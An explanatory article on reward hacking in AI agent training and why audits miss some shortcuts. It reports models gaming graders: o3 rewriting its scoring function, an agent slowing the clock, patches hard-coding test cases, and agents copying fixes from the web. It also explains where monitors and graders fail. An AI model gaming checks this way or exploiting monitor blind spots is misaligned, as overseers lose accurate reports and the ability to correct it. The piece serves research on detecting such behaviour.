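# Shortcuts That Reward-Hacking Audits Cannot Detect

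## What does a reward-hacking audit check, and what is a structural blind spot?

Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high score on a task without doing what the task's designer intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Companies now use this method to train AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. They also audit the training tasks and the records of the model's attempts for signs of hacking. These audits catch a good deal of it, but some hacks leave nothing for an auditor to find.

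### How training rewards a run

An environment is a training task together with the tools, files and grader that the agent works with. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build environments, describe a typical one as a code repository with a bug and a suite of tests that fails until someone fixes it. The agent reads the files, edits some of them, runs commands and submits its work. A run is one complete attempt, and a transcript is the stored record of a run, including the agent's actions, outputs and any written reasoning. The grader then decides the reward. In a coding task, the grader is usually a script that runs the tests and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. In other tasks, it may be a proof checker, a person, or a second AI model working from a marking scheme.

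After grading, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Algorithms such as GRPO have the model attempt the same task many times and compare the attempts. In the simplest version, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Suppose sixteen attempts to fix the bug produce fourteen failures, one honest fix, and one patch that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. The average reward is 2/16, or 0.125. Each passing attempt scores 0.875 above the average, and each failure scores 0.125 below it. The algorithm reinforces the honest fix and the fake equally because they received the same reward.

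If every attempt at a task gets the same score, the model learns nothing, because training works by comparing attempts. Environment builders therefore want tasks that are hard but that the model sometimes passes. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 tries. On a task that hard, a hack could easily be the only run in its group to pass, and then it would be the only one that training reinforces.

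### Shortcuts, and shortcuts that pay

Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines cheating on AI evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. A model cheats when it exploits the gap between "what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation", and so undermines the measurement. The paper distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model gets hold of the answer, for instance by searching the web for a walkthrough of a hacking puzzle. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the scoring. In at least 4.8% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark, models succeeded by crashing the target server with generic denial-of-service attacks instead of exploiting the vulnerability that the task was about.

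A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of earning reward in training without doing the task as its designer intended. A model can find one without planning to deceive anyone. NIST takes a similar approach to evaluations, judging a solution by whether it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no written rule and did not know it was doing anything wrong. An auditor therefore has to know what the designer intended before calling anything a shortcut.

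One easily detected reward hack comes from o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked o3 to build a system for solving programming-contest problems in the language Rust. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always reports success, then generated a minimal program for every problem. Hall and Thompson found the run in METR's collection of labelled transcripts and, in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), quote o3's reasoning that "the official scorer will believe every submission is correct". Every AI model they asked to review the log recognised the hack. An auditor could have caught it from the code or the reasoning, and the perfect score alone would have been suspicious.

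Newer models may leave auditors less evidence of cheating. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested attempted to cheat, and Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) reported that the models often did not reason about it in their chains of thought, the written reasoning where o3's explanation had appeared.

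METR points out that a model receives no reward for its scores in METR's evaluations. Hacking in those evaluations is therefore evidence of what earlier training rewarded. A rewarded shortcut is one that received reward in training and was reinforced as a result.

Something very close to this appears in public training data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined recorded runs used to train an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers had kept each run because its patch passed the task's tests, so the tests served as a reward, although the model learned by imitating the successful runs rather than by reinforcement learning. Rajan compared the behavior of 873 patches that differed from the reference fix with that of the fix, and 169 of them (19.4%) gave a different answer on a case that the task described. An AI reviewer judged 60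 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873, and the rate in a second training set was 5.4%. No person checked these labels, and counting every patch that either of two AI reviewers called wrong raises the 6.9% to 10.5%. One of the wrong patches skipped its normal processing whenever it was given the exact path that the test checked. Another identified the test's random seed and looked up the answer in a table.

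### What auditors examine

An audit can start before the agent runs. The auditor reads the environment's files: the scoring code, the configuration of the agent's container, the agent's permissions, and anything the agent can reach that might reveal the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a tool called BenchJack that automates this. It maps the places where the grader handles data that the agent controls, searches for eight classes of flaw, then writes an exploit and runs it to see what it scores. On SWE-bench, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks, a nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically was enough to mark every test as passed. Simple search rules speed up the scan, for example by listing every place where the grader executes text from the agent, but Wang and colleagues warn that such rules cover logic errors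 poorly. Anthropic also checks environments before training. In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company wrote that the check had caught numerous faulty environments, but that it had still trained on some the check missed.

A simple check after a run is to compare the test files with their original versions to see whether the agent changed them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 programming problems, each in a folder that also held test cases and the script that runs them, and flagged any edit or deletion of either. In six false alarms, Google's Gemini deleted the test script even though its solution was correct, probably because it had learned in training to clean up after itself. The check also misses tampering that leaves the files unchanged. For example, o3 replaced its scoring function inside the running program, which a comparison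 of test files on disk would not have shown.

Auditors can also re-run a finished solution on held-out tests, which the agent never saw. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and flagged any solution that passed all the visible cases but failed a hidden one. A program that has stored the visible answers will usually fail, but a legitimate program sometimes fails too because it runs too slowly or overlooks an edge case. Because the benchmark's test cases were badly distributed, Anthropic's Claude Code passed both sets in three runs with a rule of thumb that did not solve the problem in general. Rajan's comparison is a stricter form of this check. An AI model writes a small program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and the check compares the results with those of the reference fix.

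Finally, people and LLM judges (language models instructed to look for shortcuts) read what the agent did. Some judges see more than others. Gabor and colleagues gave theirs the problem and the final solution file, while METR gave its monitor the whole transcript in pieces, including any available reasoning. METR's staff then reviewed the flagged runs by hand, along with runs whose scores looked too good. Some hacks were easy to recognise because the model described its plan, while others required familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code. Anthropic also monitors runs during training. In a test on a set of realistic reward hacks, a key component of this monitoring flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue.

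### Sensitivity and false positives

An audit's sensitivity is the share of real shortcuts it flags, and its miss rate is one minus the sensitivity. Its false-positive rate is the share of honest runs it flags. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of around 5%, and at that rate its best monitor had a sensitivity of 0.87 for reward hacking. The table applies this sensitivity and false-positive rate to a hypothetical batch of 10,000 runs, 100 of which contain a shortcut.

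| | Audit flags the run | Audit passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run contains a shortcut | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Honest run | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 582 | 9,418 | 10,000 |

Only 87 of the 582 flagged runs, about 15%, contain a shortcut, so someone has to review them. The 13 misses are among the 9,418 unflagged runs, which nobody has a reason to reopen. In a real audit, only the bottom row is visible at the start. The 87% sensitivity is an average over different kinds of shortcut. An audit with that sensitivity might catch roughly 87% of every kind, or all of most kinds and none of one.

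### Ordinary misses and structural blind spots

Many misses are ordinary. In one of METR's runs, an agent that had to speed up some code replaced the clock function with a version that ran a thousand times too slow, so that the scorer would measure almost no elapsed time. It even left a comment about shrinking "the notion of time seen by the scorer". The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. All the evidence was in the transcript, and a better monitor would have caught it. Sampling also causes ordinary misses, because an auditor who reads one run in a hundred will miss rare shortcuts by chance.

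More work reduces misses like these. Suppose that a kind of shortcut appears in a fraction *f* of runs, and that the audit flags it with sensitivity *s* when it examines such a run. If the auditor examines *n* runs picked at random, the chance of flagging no example at all is

(1 − *f* × *s*)ⁿ

If *f* is 1% and *s* is 0.87, that chance is about 42% after 100 runs and a little over 1% after 500. If *s* is zero, the chance is 100% for every *n*.

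A structural blind spot is a kind of shortcut that an audit would miss however many runs it examined, because the audit's evidence or checks cannot reveal it. A more perceptive reader with the same evidence and checks would do no better. For these shortcuts, *s* in the formula is zero. An audit that flags some honest runs by mistake may also flag a few runs that use these shortcuts, but the evidence would not support those flags.

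Four kinds of shortcut can escape an audit. A shortcut may leave the same files, test results and transcript as an honest solution. It may fool a grader that the auditors also trust, so that they repeat the grader's error. It may be a small part of otherwise real work, enough to raise the reward but too little to stand out. Or it may be of a kind for which no check exists, often because nobody has thought of it.

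Anthropic's test of its monitoring included hacks similar to two of these. The hacks it did not reliably detect included runs that completed only the part of the task the grader would look at, and one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. The monitoring may still detect such hacks some of the time, so these may have been ordinary misses rather than structural blind spots.

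Whether a shortcut falls in a blind spot depends on the audit. The wrong patches in Rajan's data had passed their tests, and rerunning the same tests any number of times would not have exposed them. Running the patches beside the reference fix did. Some blind spots therefore exist only because of the evidence or graders now in use. An auditor who records more of each run, or uses a grader without the old one's weakness, can then use an ordinary search to look for the shortcuts they hid. For some tasks, though, a better grader may not exist.

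A missed shortcut matters because the weight update depends on the reward, not on what an auditor later finds. In the example of the sixteen runs, the fake patch changed the model as much as the honest fix did. The model is then slightly more likely to try the same thing on the next task, where it may be rewarded again. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common in this way, and Rajan cites evidence that hacking learned in coding environments can spread into wider misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, added a classifier to monitor them, and kept some of them closed until people could review them by hand. Such a pause prevents new rewards for shortcuts in those environments,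 but it does not reverse the updates that earlier rewards caused.

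## Can a shortcut leave the same evidence as an honest solution?

A shortcut can leave the same evidence as an honest solution, and an audit that relies on that evidence then cannot tell them apart. Suppose a model copies a bug fix from the web in one run and works out the same fix in another, and the auditor keeps only the final patch. The two patches are identical, so any rule the auditor follows will flag each with the same probability. The audit's sensitivity to these shortcuts therefore equals its false-positive rate on the matching honest runs.

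Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a version of this for training with automatic graders. They imagine a monitor that has every prompt, response and reward, as well as the model's weights, but has no information about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts. They compare a case where every response the grader accepted is correct with one where some accepted responses are wrong. The rewards are the same in both cases, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. The monitor therefore raises an alarm equally often in both, and a longer record from the same grader doesn't help.

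Real auditors usually know more than this monitor, because they can often judge for themselves whether an answer is right. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that got those two right and earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Anyone who applied the rules to the whole sequence would have noticed the errors. A new kind of evidence can distinguish a shortcut from an honest solution even when more of the old kind would not. When the researchers labelled a random quarter of the accepted answers as right or wrong, and used those labels to adjust the training, 95.2% of the answers were correct.

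### When the evidence is similar but not identical

Most shortcuts differ a little from honest work, at least some of the time. A standard result in statistics limits how well an audit can use a small difference to tell the two apart.

Let *P*(*e*) be the probability that an honest run produces the evidence *e*, and *Q*(*e*) the probability that a shortcut run does. Let *a*(*e*) be the probability, between 0 and 1, that the audit flags a run with that evidence. Adding up over all possible evidence gives

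sensitivity = Σ *a*(*e*) *Q*(*e*)

false-positive rate = Σ *a*(*e*) *P*(*e*)

sensitivity − false-positive rate = Σ *a*(*e*) [*Q*(*e*) − *P*(*e*)]

The last sum is largest when the audit flags all the evidence that shortcuts produce more often than honest runs do, and nothing else. Its value is then the sum of *Q*(*e*) − *P*(*e*) over that evidence alone, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. So for every audit,

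sensitivity ≤ false-positive rate + total variation distance

If the distance is 0.10 and the auditor tolerates a false-positive rate of 1%, the sensitivity is at most 11%. The distance could be 0.10 if one shortcut in ten left an unmistakable trace and the other nine looked exactly like honest runs. An audit that flagged every run with a trace, plus a random 1% of the rest, would catch 10.9% of the shortcuts. In a batch of 10,000 runs that included 100 shortcuts, it would catch about 11 shortcuts and flag 99 honest runs. To reach the 87% sensitivity of METR's best monitor at this distance, an auditor would have to flag at least 77% of the honest runs, or more than 7,600 in this batch.

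The same inequality appears in research on detecting AI-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses it to derive a limit on how well any such detector can perform, and proves that the limit is tight by constructing a case that reaches it. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies the inequality to universities' attempts to catch students who submit AI-written essays. Improving the detector cannot raise the limit, so Garland recommends collecting richer evidence than a single document, such as drafts or an oral defence.

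A detector's results give a lower bound on the distance between the evidence left by shortcuts and by honest solutions, but no upper bound. For METR's monitor, the lower bound is about 0.82, its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. A monitor that does no better than chance proves much less because, as Garland points out, it may simply be a poor monitor.

Pooling runs can also help an auditor detect cheating. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if two sources differ at all, the distance between batches from each source approaches 1 as the batches grow. An auditor might therefore establish that a model usually cheats on some task without being able to tell whether it cheated in any single run. This requires that the runs in a batch come from the same source, and it doesn't help if the distance for one run is exactly zero, because the distance then stays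 zero however many runs are pooled.

### What an audit loses without the agent's reasoning

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public test of how much one kind of evidence matters. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks in which an agent uses a command line to do jobs such as configuring a server or training a small model. They added a prompt to each task telling the agent to look for ways to pass the grader without solving the task as intended. In more than 40,000 attempts, agents appeared to hack 395 of the tasks at least once. After further attempts, automated classification and manual spot checks, the team confirmed that 331 tasks were hackable, about 18% of the original set.

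The final dataset contains 6,289 runs of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 under the cheating prompt. Of these, 3,632 were hacks, 1,216 solved the task honestly despite the prompt, and 1,441 earned no reward. Claude produced 1,027 of the honest solutions and Gemini 38. The researchers sorted the hacks into eleven categories, and a run can belong to several.

| Category | Runs | What the agent did |
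|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Passed the tests with code that does no real work |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Made up the expected output without computing it |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | Met the letter of the specification but not its intent |
| Structural extraction | 529 | Read the grader's source code or the answer key |
| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaced or patched system tools or standard libraries |
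| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Used a trivially simple method that happened to pass |
| Mutable input tampering | 322 | Changed shared data through a side channel |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | Inserted dead code to satisfy a check of the source text |
| Metric spoofing | 236 | Manipulated timers, counters or scores |
| Security downgrading | 80 | Weakened security while reporting compliance |
| Deceptive rationalisation | 38 | Presented the exploit as legitimate |

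Bercovich and colleagues then tested whether an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, could recognise the hacks. They prepared three versions of each hacking run: the original, a version with the reasoning rewritten to remove any mention of hacking, and a version with only the agent's actions and their results. For comparison, they used 2,352 successful runs made without the cheating prompt. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the judge caught 82% of the hacks in the original version, 62% with the reasoning rewritten, and 44% with only the actions and results.

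Rewriting the reasoning lowered the judge's AUC most in two categories, algorithmic simplification (by 0.04) and constraint loopholes (by 0.03), compared with 0.02 overall. The AUC is the chance that the judge gives a random hack a higher suspicion score than a random honest run. The researchers give no such breakdown for actions alone. In both categories, whether a run counts as a hack depends heavily on what the task's designer wanted. An honest engineer might also choose a very simple method, and the commands look the same whether or not the agent knew that the method was inadequate.

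These percentages may not apply to hacks that arise during training. A model that has just been told to cheat is likely to write about cheating, so the original transcripts may be more revealing than those of a model that finds a hack by itself. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which monitors trained on prompted hacks often failed on hacks that arose during training. The honest runs have the same average suspicion score in all three comparisons, so the researchers probably left the reasoning in those runs. A judge that saw only the actions from both honest and hacking runs might do better or worse than 44%.

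Even 44% is well above the 5% expected from guessing, so actions alone still distinguish many of these hacks from honest work. But much of the judge's evidence came from the reasoning, and some kinds of training can make reasoning less revealing.

### Answers found and answers worked out

Copying is the clearest case of a shortcut that the final answer doesn't reveal. Many coding tasks come from real bugs that have since been fixed, and the fix may still be on the web or in the code repository's history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, in which an AI agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. By the agent's count, the model had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs. The model found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of all runs,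 and extracted it from the repository's history in 9%.

Held-out tests would not expose these runs, and neither would Rajan's comparison with the reference fix, because a copy of the reference fix behaves exactly like it. But an auditor who reads the commands in the transcript can tell a copied patch from an original one, even when the patches are identical. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the traces that each way of finding an answer leaves in the transcript, such as commands that download a patch file or search old commits.

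Jain also reran the benchmark with the repository history removed and most internet access blocked. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus's score fell less than the audit might suggest. If 63% of its original successes came from looking up the fix, those tasks made up about 55 points of its score, but the score fell by only 14 points. Even if Opus solved every task it had failed before, it must have passed at least half of the looked-up tasks again in the second run. We can't tell from the scores alone whether it worked out those answers or remembered them.

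Models copy answers in training too. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes training an agent on a mixture of tasks, reports that in some runs the model took fixes from repository history or copied a finished implementation from a leftover build folder. The developers removed these leaks after noticing them. Leaks can be hard to anticipate. CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the evaluations in Hamin and Edelman's paper, discovered that agents had found a puzzle's solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

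### Recall and reasoning

A model can also reproduce an answer it saw in earlier training, which involves no download or suspicious command. Researchers disagree about whether this is cheating. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counts recall as honest work because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, count it as an exploit if the model acts on remembered code, and point out that no sandbox can block it. The answer should depend on the task designer's purpose. A remembered fix is fine if the aim is to repair software, but it defeats a task meant to teach debugging.

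Ludwig and colleagues had three LLM judges read each agent's thoughts for signs of recall. The judges found that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next successfully used remembered code in 20.7% of its runs on a set of bug-fixing tasks when it had internet access, and in 33.9% when it did not. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 of the runs without internet access. The judges reported a successful exploit in 30 of these, nearly all of which would have involved memory, but the researchers agreed on only 12. The researchers also found successful exploits in another 12 runs that the judges had missed.

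A prompt that told the agent to write its own solution and not to recall existing code reduced the judges' figure for recalled code from 33.9% to 8.7%. The pass rate rose slightly, from 76.9% to 79.0%. The model may not have needed to recall code, or it may have kept using remembered code without mentioning it. Judges who rely on the model's stated thoughts could not detect such unmentioned use.

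Other evidence might do better. *E2E-SWE* (2026) measures how many of the 12-token sequences in a model's code (a token is a word or part of one) also occur in the original project. This detects verbatim copying but can miss a remembered solution whose variables have been renamed. *ReproBAIT* (2026) has an LLM judge look for several non-obvious details that match the original code and ignore standard choices any competent programmer might make. *ReproBAIT* calls the results imperfect evidence because the judge can miss remembered solutions and can also flag independent ones.

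Changing the problem is a more direct test. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) distinguish reasoning out a new program, reconstructing a familiar one and replaying memorised text. They expect reasoning to fail on novel problems, reconstruction to weaken when the problem takes an unfamiliar form, and replay to break as soon as the memorised text no longer fits. In their tests of 15 models on well-known algorithms, a model's pass rate on the same algorithm could drop by more than 10 percentage points when a network of points was given as a grid of numbers instead of a list of links. *RepoReasoner* (2026) rewrote problems to change their inputs and outputs but keep their logic, and all seven models it reports did worse. DeepSeek-R1, for example, fell from 69.1% to 65.0%. The models kept most of their performance, so memory seems to explain only part of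 it. Because these tests compare scores over many problems, they can't establish how a model arrived at a particular answer.

For single runs, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measured how early a model could have given its answer. They trained models on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. The models learned to copy it while writing reasoning that looked normal. The researchers cut the reasoning off at various points, forced the model to answer, and recorded how soon it could earn the reward. A model that had copied the answer could give it almost from the start. In one comparison, this method had an F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right) close to 1.0, while a monitor that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. The researchers could also replace the hint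 with a wrong number and see whether the answer changed. A model should also be able to answer early if it remembers the solution or if the problem is easy, so an early answer alone can't show whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out.

### Exploits that look like honest failures

An honest failure can resemble a shortcut as closely as an honest success can. Kezendirane built a simulated office task in which an agent checks orders against delivery records. The agent's score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete, so it can raise the score by removing unfinished orders or by marking them complete without checking. In each of three scripted examples with six orders, the agent scores 100% but has really finished only half the work. The first agent checked all six orders but made mistakes in three, the second checked three and marked all six complete, and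 the third checked three and deleted the rest from its list.

The score and the true progress are the same for all three agents, so an auditor with only those numbers can't tell them apart. Kezendirane separated them by replaying each run, undoing the suspicious action in the final result, and recalculating the score. The honest agent's score stayed at 100%, while the other two agents' scores fell to 50%.

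Kezendirane then asked whether LLM monitors could tell the difference using the agents' reports, their action logs, and a summary of how each action had changed the list. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the task 60 times without being prompted to cheat. Those runs included 14 exploit attempts and 35 honest failures.

| Monitor | Exploit attempts flagged | Honest failures flagged | Difference between the rates |
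|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, told to look for two specific actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 36 points |
| Llama 8B, told to look for any unearned gain in score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to look for any unearned gain in score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 61 points |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 97 points |

The two rules were bound to do well because they are the definitions Kezendirane used to label the attempts. But their result shows that the log contained nearly everything needed to separate the two groups. The small monitor's misses were ordinary errors, even though changing its prompt only traded missed exploits for false alarms. All these rates are rough because there were only 14 exploits.

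More evidence did not always help. Under its first prompt, the small monitor flagged 10 exploits and 10 honest failures without the summary of changes, and 13 exploits and 20 honest failures with it. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an account of the mathematics of AI-text detection, notes that additional text can never make the best possible classifier worse, but actual monitors fall short of the best possible.

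Kezendirane also tried an exploit that none of the prompts mentioned, in which the agent adds extra orders to its list and completes them to raise its percentage. Gemini flagged none of 25 scripted examples. It described the extra work correctly in most of its explanations but did not treat it as manipulation, even under the prompt about unearned gains. Using only the action log, the 8B monitor flagged all 25 examples and none of 25 similar honest failures. But every explanation it gave wrongly claimed that the agent had removed orders from the list. The monitor was useful as an alarm, but a reviewer who checked its explanations might well have dismissed its flags.

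### Is an undetectable shortcut simply a solution?

A shortcut that nobody can tell from a solution often counts as one for someone who only wants a bug fixed, since a copied patch works as well as the same patch written from scratch. This no longer holds if the two would behave differently on new inputs, if the method matters, or if the model learns something different from taking the shortcut.

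The easiest check is to run a program on new inputs. Two programs can pass the same tests and still behave differently elsewhere, as with the rule of thumb that passed the hidden tests of Gabor and colleagues. If a program fails on an input that the task covers, it isn't a solution, and running it on that input would reveal the failure. People can also find differences that tests overlook. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches that AI agents had written for one benchmark. Passing the same tests is therefore weak evidence that two patches are equally good, though the rejection rate doesn't measure cheating, since many of the patches were presumably honest but poor work.

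How an agent reaches a solution matters when the task's designer cares about more than the result. Jain notes that some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses the material around it, and in those, searching the repository's history may be part of the task. In a task meant to measure or teach debugging, the same search defeats the purpose, even if it produces the same patch.

In training, what the model learns matters most. The reward also reinforces search commands that an auditor of the final patch never sees, so two runs with the same patch can train different habits into the model. If the whole transcripts match, including the reasoning, and the same model produced both in the same context for the same relative reward, then the training update is the same and the objection holds as far as learning goes. But two different models, or one model at two stages of training, could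 write the same text through different internal processes, one remembering the fix and the other deriving it. Training would then strengthen a different ability in each, and the difference would appear on a bug that neither had seen.

Gui offers some evidence that models learn to look for answers. Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from large software projects, but blocked the network and removed all later history so there was no fix to find. Nearly every model searched for one anyway, mostly on the harder tasks. One recalled that a fix existed, tried to download it, looked for it in the local history, and then worked out its own. Gui concludes that the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers.

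Gui's explanation is plausible, but Gui tested finished models and did not observe their training. Programmers also look through a project's history for good reasons. Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 looked up most of its fixes, but in Gui's tests it made no such attempts, apart from some package queries that Gui considers ordinary engineering. However, Jain's runs had working internet access, while Gui's agents could only read files and plan a fix. Jain also found that attempts became more frequent when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Researchers could test Gui's explanation directly by training two copies of one model, one in leaky environments and one in sealed ones, and comparing how often each searches for a fix when there is none to find.

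## What if the auditors trust the same grader that was fooled?

An auditor who judges a run with the grader that rewarded it will repeat that grader's mistakes. A different grader helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Every rewarded shortcut has already passed the training grader, so the audit's sensitivity depends on how often the auditor's grader rejects bad solutions that the training grader accepted. It may reject a much smaller share of these than of bad solutions in general.

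### How correlated errors weaken a second check

Suppose the training grader wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of bad solutions, and the auditor's grader a share *p*₂. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both graders accept exactly the same bad solutions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept as

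*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If the training grader and the auditor's grader each wrongly accept 10% of bad solutions and their errors are independent, they both accept the same 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, this overlap rises by 0.8 × 0.09, or 7.2 percentage points, to 8.2%. Out of 1,000 bad solutions, the training grader accepts 100. The auditor's grader would reject 90 of those 100 if the errors were independent, but only 18 with the 0.8 correlation.

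| Correlation between errors | Bad solutions that both graders accept | Rewarded shortcuts that the auditor's grader catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If someone tested the auditor's grader on a random sample of bad solutions, it would reject 90% of them, whatever the correlation. They might then expect the audit to catch 90% of rewarded shortcuts.

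Averaging the scores of several judges does not solve the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) considers *J* judges whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation *ρ*. The error in their average score has variance σ²(1/*J* + *ρ*(*J* − 1)/*J*). At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of judges would leave 80% of a single judge's error variance. A model that tries many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to keep an answer that the judges overrate, and they can overrate it by more as the number of tries grows.

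Afrin and Shihab also prove, much as Moya and colleagues did for a single grader, that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error all the judges share. If every judge scores an answer two points too high, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better and every judge were right. An auditor again needs outside information about quality.

### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

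Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and treating every output they agreed on as correct. Both ideas assume that separately written programs rarely fail on the same input.

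*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption on 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and it counted as finished once it had passed 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

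Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Students from both universities made each of the faults that Knight and Leveson had found in several programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, but forgot to include 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary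 testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. If testing does have that effect, the flaws that remain in a training environment after several similar checks may mostly be ones that all of those checks miss.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who found that using several versions can improve reliability even when their failures are not independent.

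### How similar are the mistakes of language models?

Language models may have more in common than those students did, because they often learn from the same text and are trained in similar ways. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models' answers to multiple-choice questions, correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. When models from different developers were grouped by accuracy, the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models made more correlated errors. In one extreme case, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

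Judges also favour models that resemble them. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one implies or contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which gave the panel about as much statistical weight as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% Kohli calculates for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable differences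 of interpretation.

Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With error rates of about 8%, that correlation means that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42 on average) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

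These averages are all below the worked example's 0.8. At a correlation of 0.56, an auditor's grader with the example's 10% error rate would catch about 40% of rewarded shortcuts. But Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured correlations on ordinary test questions, and the correlation could be higher or lower on shortcuts that a model found by training against one of the graders.

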